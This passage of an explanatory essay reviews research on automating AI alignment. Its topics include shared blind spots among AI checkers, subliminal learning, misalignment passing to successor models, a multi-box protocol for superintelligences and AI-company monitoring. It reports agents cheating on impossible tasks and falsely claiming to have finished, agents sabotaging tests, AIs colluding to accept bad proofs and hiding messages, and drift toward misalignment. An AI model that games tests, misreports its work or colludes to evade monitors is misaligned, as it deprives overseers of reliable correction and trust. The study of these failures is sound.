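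Human science has always contained such errors. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. The delay did little harm in physics, but people might not discover an error in alignment until developers had deployed a misaligned AI.

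Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research would be harder to spot than human ones:

- Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
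- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and miss connections between results.
- A solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that humans can't follow.

The last reason is close to step 4, but the other four would apply even if the agents were no more intelligent than their reviewers.

The paper cites tests with impossible programming tasks as evidence that agents already make serious errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. Researchers caught these errors, so the tests don't show that such errors escape review. Bowkis and colleagues say that many are still relatively easy to catch, and their claim about errors that nobody will notice is a prediction.

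One possible remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may only learn to predict the results of poor tests. To find out whether it had learned more than that, developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

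The other remedy is scalable oversight, which would break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the pieces would still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a small model with a planted fault reveals about a much larger model. The pieces are also difficult to recombine, because debate breaks a claim into deductive steps, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Irving, who co-wrote the paper making this criticism, helped to invent debate and has good reason to want it to work.

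The argument shows how a false assessment could arise but includes no estimate of how often that would happen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could help. Agents could continue research projects whose outcomes are known to people but too recent to be in the agents' training data. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, also with AI help, could try to find them.

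### Three checks and one blind spot

Suppose an evaluator combines three checks that each miss 10% of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, only 0.1% get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss exactly the same flaws, 10% get past, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Most real cases will fall in between. Let s be the share of flaws that lie in a blind spot common to all three checks, and suppose each check independently misses any other flaw with probability m. If each check still misses 10% of flaws overall, then m is (0.1 − s)/(1 − s), and the share of flaws that gets past all three is s + (1 − s)m³. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent is scheming after it passes all three checks, assuming that people put that chance at 10% beforehand and that the checks never accuse a harmless agent.

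| Flaws in the shared blind spot | Flaws that all three checks miss | Chance that an agent they clear is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 0.55% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |

If checks share a blind spot that covers only one flaw in a hundred, together they miss more than ten times as many flaws as they appear to. Adding checks of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the share of missed flaws can never fall below s, the share in the blind spot.

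Suppose three AI checkers all miss the same 10% of flaws. Adding a fourth AI with the same blind spot would leave the figure at 10%. Adding a human who finds only 40% of flaws, but is just as likely to find the ones the AIs miss, would reduce it to 6%. A much weaker checker can therefore be more useful than another equally capable AI if it makes different mistakes. This counts against the equal-aligner thesis, though training AIs on human approval would reduce the advantage by removing the errors that humans notice.

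There is evidence that AI systems' mistakes overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on agents doing alignment research, reports that independent runs arrived at the same strategies and failed in the same ways, even though each could have developed very differently.

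A model's agreement with itself is no safer as a guide. Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers when a question is asked in different forms or more than once. An agent in Anthropic's April trial used this idea to make a student's judgements of two answers consistent regardless of their order. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on 108 models with planted faults. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and the broad malice that can follow from training on narrow bad behaviour. But all seven made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs.

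One explanation is that consistency training removes faults that appear only under some conditions and strengthens those that appear under all of them. For example, a model that always flatters is already consistent, so the training would strengthen its flattery. This explanation may be incomplete, because Africa and Mani found that retraining a model on its own answers produced much of the improvement even without selecting for agreement.

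### What a model passes to its successor

Errors can also pass from one generation to the next. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences its successor's training or sabotages the tests that would expose it. The successor then does the same, with greater ability. They argue that this could happen but don't test it. They also report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If tests missed misalignment in Agent 0 in the same way, the chain would start with an untrustworthy agent.

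A model might have a motive for such interference. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that a model could see a successor with the same lineage as another self, which would give it a reason to reproduce itself in the successor instead of following instructions.

But an AI aligner could pass on its misalignment without intending to. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, it also came to prefer owls. Training on numbers from a misaligned model likewise produced a misaligned model, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. A human or AI checker who read the training data would have found nothing wrong with it.

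Subliminal learning did not appear when teacher and student were built on different underlying models, so it is most worrying where developers train one version of a model on the output of another version with the same starting point. Africa and Mani tried to use the effect in their own experiments but couldn't produce it reliably enough.

In a related experiment, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on examples of AI agents performing harmless tasks. Models trained on examples written by Gemini leaked information in 15.5% of tests, compared with 11.0% for examples written by Claude and 4.6% without this training. Gemini and Claude had received identical instructions and tasks. The difference between the Gemini and Claude leak rates is modest, and rates of blackmail stayed near zero. Still, checking only whether each example was harmless would have missed both increases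 in leaking.

Misbehaviour can spread without any training. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), language models played repeated games in which each could cooperate with the others or exploit them. Ordinary models became more antisocial, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse. Many copies of an honest agent working together might therefore be less trustworthy than one copy tested alone.

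### Several superintelligences in separate boxes

In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) proposes having equally capable AIs check one another, without trusting any one of them. Developers would put several very different superintelligences in isolated "boxes", from which they couldn't talk to people or directly to one another. Each could modify itself only if the others approved its request. Once it considered itself aligned, it would submit a proof in ordinary language, and outside monitors would attach a record of its hardware and software. The others would then declare the proof valid or point out a flaw, without seeing one another's verdicts.

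A superintelligence would gain reputation for correct verdicts and lose it for incorrect ones. It could leave its box once it had a high reputation and several others with high reputations had accepted its proof. The protocol would terminate any superintelligence that the others caught hiding messages in its submissions.

Since no human judges the proofs, the protocol treats as correct the majority view within the largest group of superintelligences that consistently agree with one another. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students agree, while liars who haven't settled on a tyre probably won't.

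People would still have to trust the boxes, the monitors and the claim that the superintelligences were different enough to make different mistakes. Negozio doesn't explain how to build the boxes or make the superintelligences different, and he assumes that a superintelligence can align itself. He also relies on a conjecture that very intelligent minds converge on the truth, including the truth about what people mean by "aligned".

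The main weakness is that superintelligences could agree on a lie without communicating. A verdict on a proof has only two possible answers, compared with four for the professor's question, and the rules make accepting attractive. All the superintelligences presumably want to get out, and accepting a proof that leads to a release earns a lot of reputation if the group counts the proof as correct. Each could work out for itself that they would all benefit from accepting every proof. They could give the same verdict without sharing a definition of "aligned", so the weakness remains despite Negozio's reply to a similar worry, which is that liars would have to pick the same false definition out of infinitely many.

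In a stricter version, several groups would run separately, and each group's candidate for release would examine the other groups' complete records. One aligned candidate could then block all the others, but there would be no protection if the candidates had all passed by accepting one another's bad proofs.

### A predictor without goals, or many narrow tools

Bengio's guardrail would have no goals that lying could serve. It is one use of a broader design that he calls Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI to speed up scientific research.

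People would have to trust that the aligner lacked goals and that its probabilities were accurate. They could test the probabilities on ordinary events. If it gave each of 1,000 actions a 1% chance of causing a minor fault, about ten of them should do so. They couldn't run the same test on catastrophes, where accuracy would matter most. Somebody would also have to define harm and decide how much risk to accept.

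The main objection is that a predictor good enough for the job might develop goals. Carlsmith describes the view that any AI doing science at the level of top humans would scheme by default, either because such work requires long-term planning or because the AI would begin to ask itself what it really wanted. He doesn't examine this view at length, but points out that a research field can have a long-term goal while each system in it does limited, short-term tasks. Answering questions about evidence that others have collected seems to require less planning than choosing which experiments to run. Even so, a company could turn a predictor without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer.

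Narrow tools would divide the work further. One AI might search activations, another check mathematical proofs and a third make forecasts. People would have to trust each tool only at its own task, and they could often test its reliability there. Such tools also wouldn't need to know much about human psychology or computer security, which would help an AI manipulate people or escape. General models already learn about these subjects from their training text, so companies would have to train quite different models to get this benefit.

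No narrow tool would provide an overall judgement, so people would have to combine the results into a safety assessment, a task Bowkis and colleagues think people do badly. Dividing the work also doesn't guarantee that people can judge the pieces. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of casual online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if each worker got only a small part of it and heard AIs debate the issues.

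### Smaller steps

Developers could also keep the gap between generations small, hoping that methods that worked on one agent would still work on the next. But people would have to trust that small changes in the agents' aims didn't add up. The calculations on chained oversight showed that more steps can lower the chance that the whole chain succeeds. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) also provides some evidence of gradual drift. Researchers repeatedly trained a safe model on its own safe answers while giving it an extra, harmless cue, and each trained model became the teacher for the next round. Over several rounds, the model gave increasingly misaligned answers to harmful requests that it had originally refused.

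Developers could miss such drift if they compared each new agent only with its predecessor. Suppose they accept any agent whose honesty score is no more than 2% below its predecessor's. Twenty successive agents could each pass, yet the last could score a third lower than Agent 0, because 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. Comparing every agent with Agent 0 would reveal the decline, provided the score still measured honesty in the more capable agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that theorists have proved that goals survive self-modification in idealised agents under certain conditions, but that it is an open question how well safeguards hold up over long series of updates to real language models.

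A small increase in ability can also have a large effect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to manipulate its own training. Every earlier study that assumed agents couldn't do this would become unreliable at the same time, even if the new agent scored only slightly higher on general tests.

### Leaving the system unbuilt

If none of these arrangements is good enough, people can decline to build a system that nobody can check, or wait until somebody can. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for backing off altogether. In 2026, leaders of the companies building the most capable systems began to call for a slower pace. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026). Sam Altman,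 who heads OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Pistillo and colleagues report that he also told the United Nations Security Council that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening".

Anthropic's figures give some support to that worry. By the company's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records. Reading flagged records is far better than picking at random, but people depended on other AIs to decide what was suspicious.

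Pistillo and colleagues say in their summary that decisions about safety and deployment are increasingly passing to AI agents. In their more detailed account, they say that humans still make the most consequential decisions, though companies may soon begin to delegate them. If the detailed account is right, there is still time to decide which of these decisions humans should keep.

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to slowing down. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80% of its sessions waiting for human input. If the same were true of a whole project, removing the humans would make it five times as fast. A company that kept its people in charge could fall behind one that didn't. AI companies expect that an early lead could last once AI models help build their successors. The leading company can say that it will slow down later, when the danger is closer, but its rivals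 may then be only a few months behind.

Another reply is that AI could speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up everything else, so a fixed share of a company's resources might be enough to keep pace. That again depends on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith supports restraint but doubts that governments and companies could sustain a global pause, and he thinks it unwise to count on one. He sees automated research as a way to get more out of any extra time people can secure. Waiting for enhanced human researchers would probably take more restraint than he expects.

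Companies also need a way to confirm that their rivals are keeping their promises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators about the same access as employees. Amodei and Altman have both committed their companies to this. In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and be able to take serious concerns to the company's board. They suggest the evaluators could also check compliance with any future agreement on pacing.

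Looking for a very large training run would be easier than checking a superintelligence's aims. Such a run needs many processors, a lot of electricity and a staff who know about it, so evaluators could look for one without understanding any AI's aims. A ban on letting agents improve their successors would be harder to enforce, because much of that work looks like the ordinary programming that agents already do.
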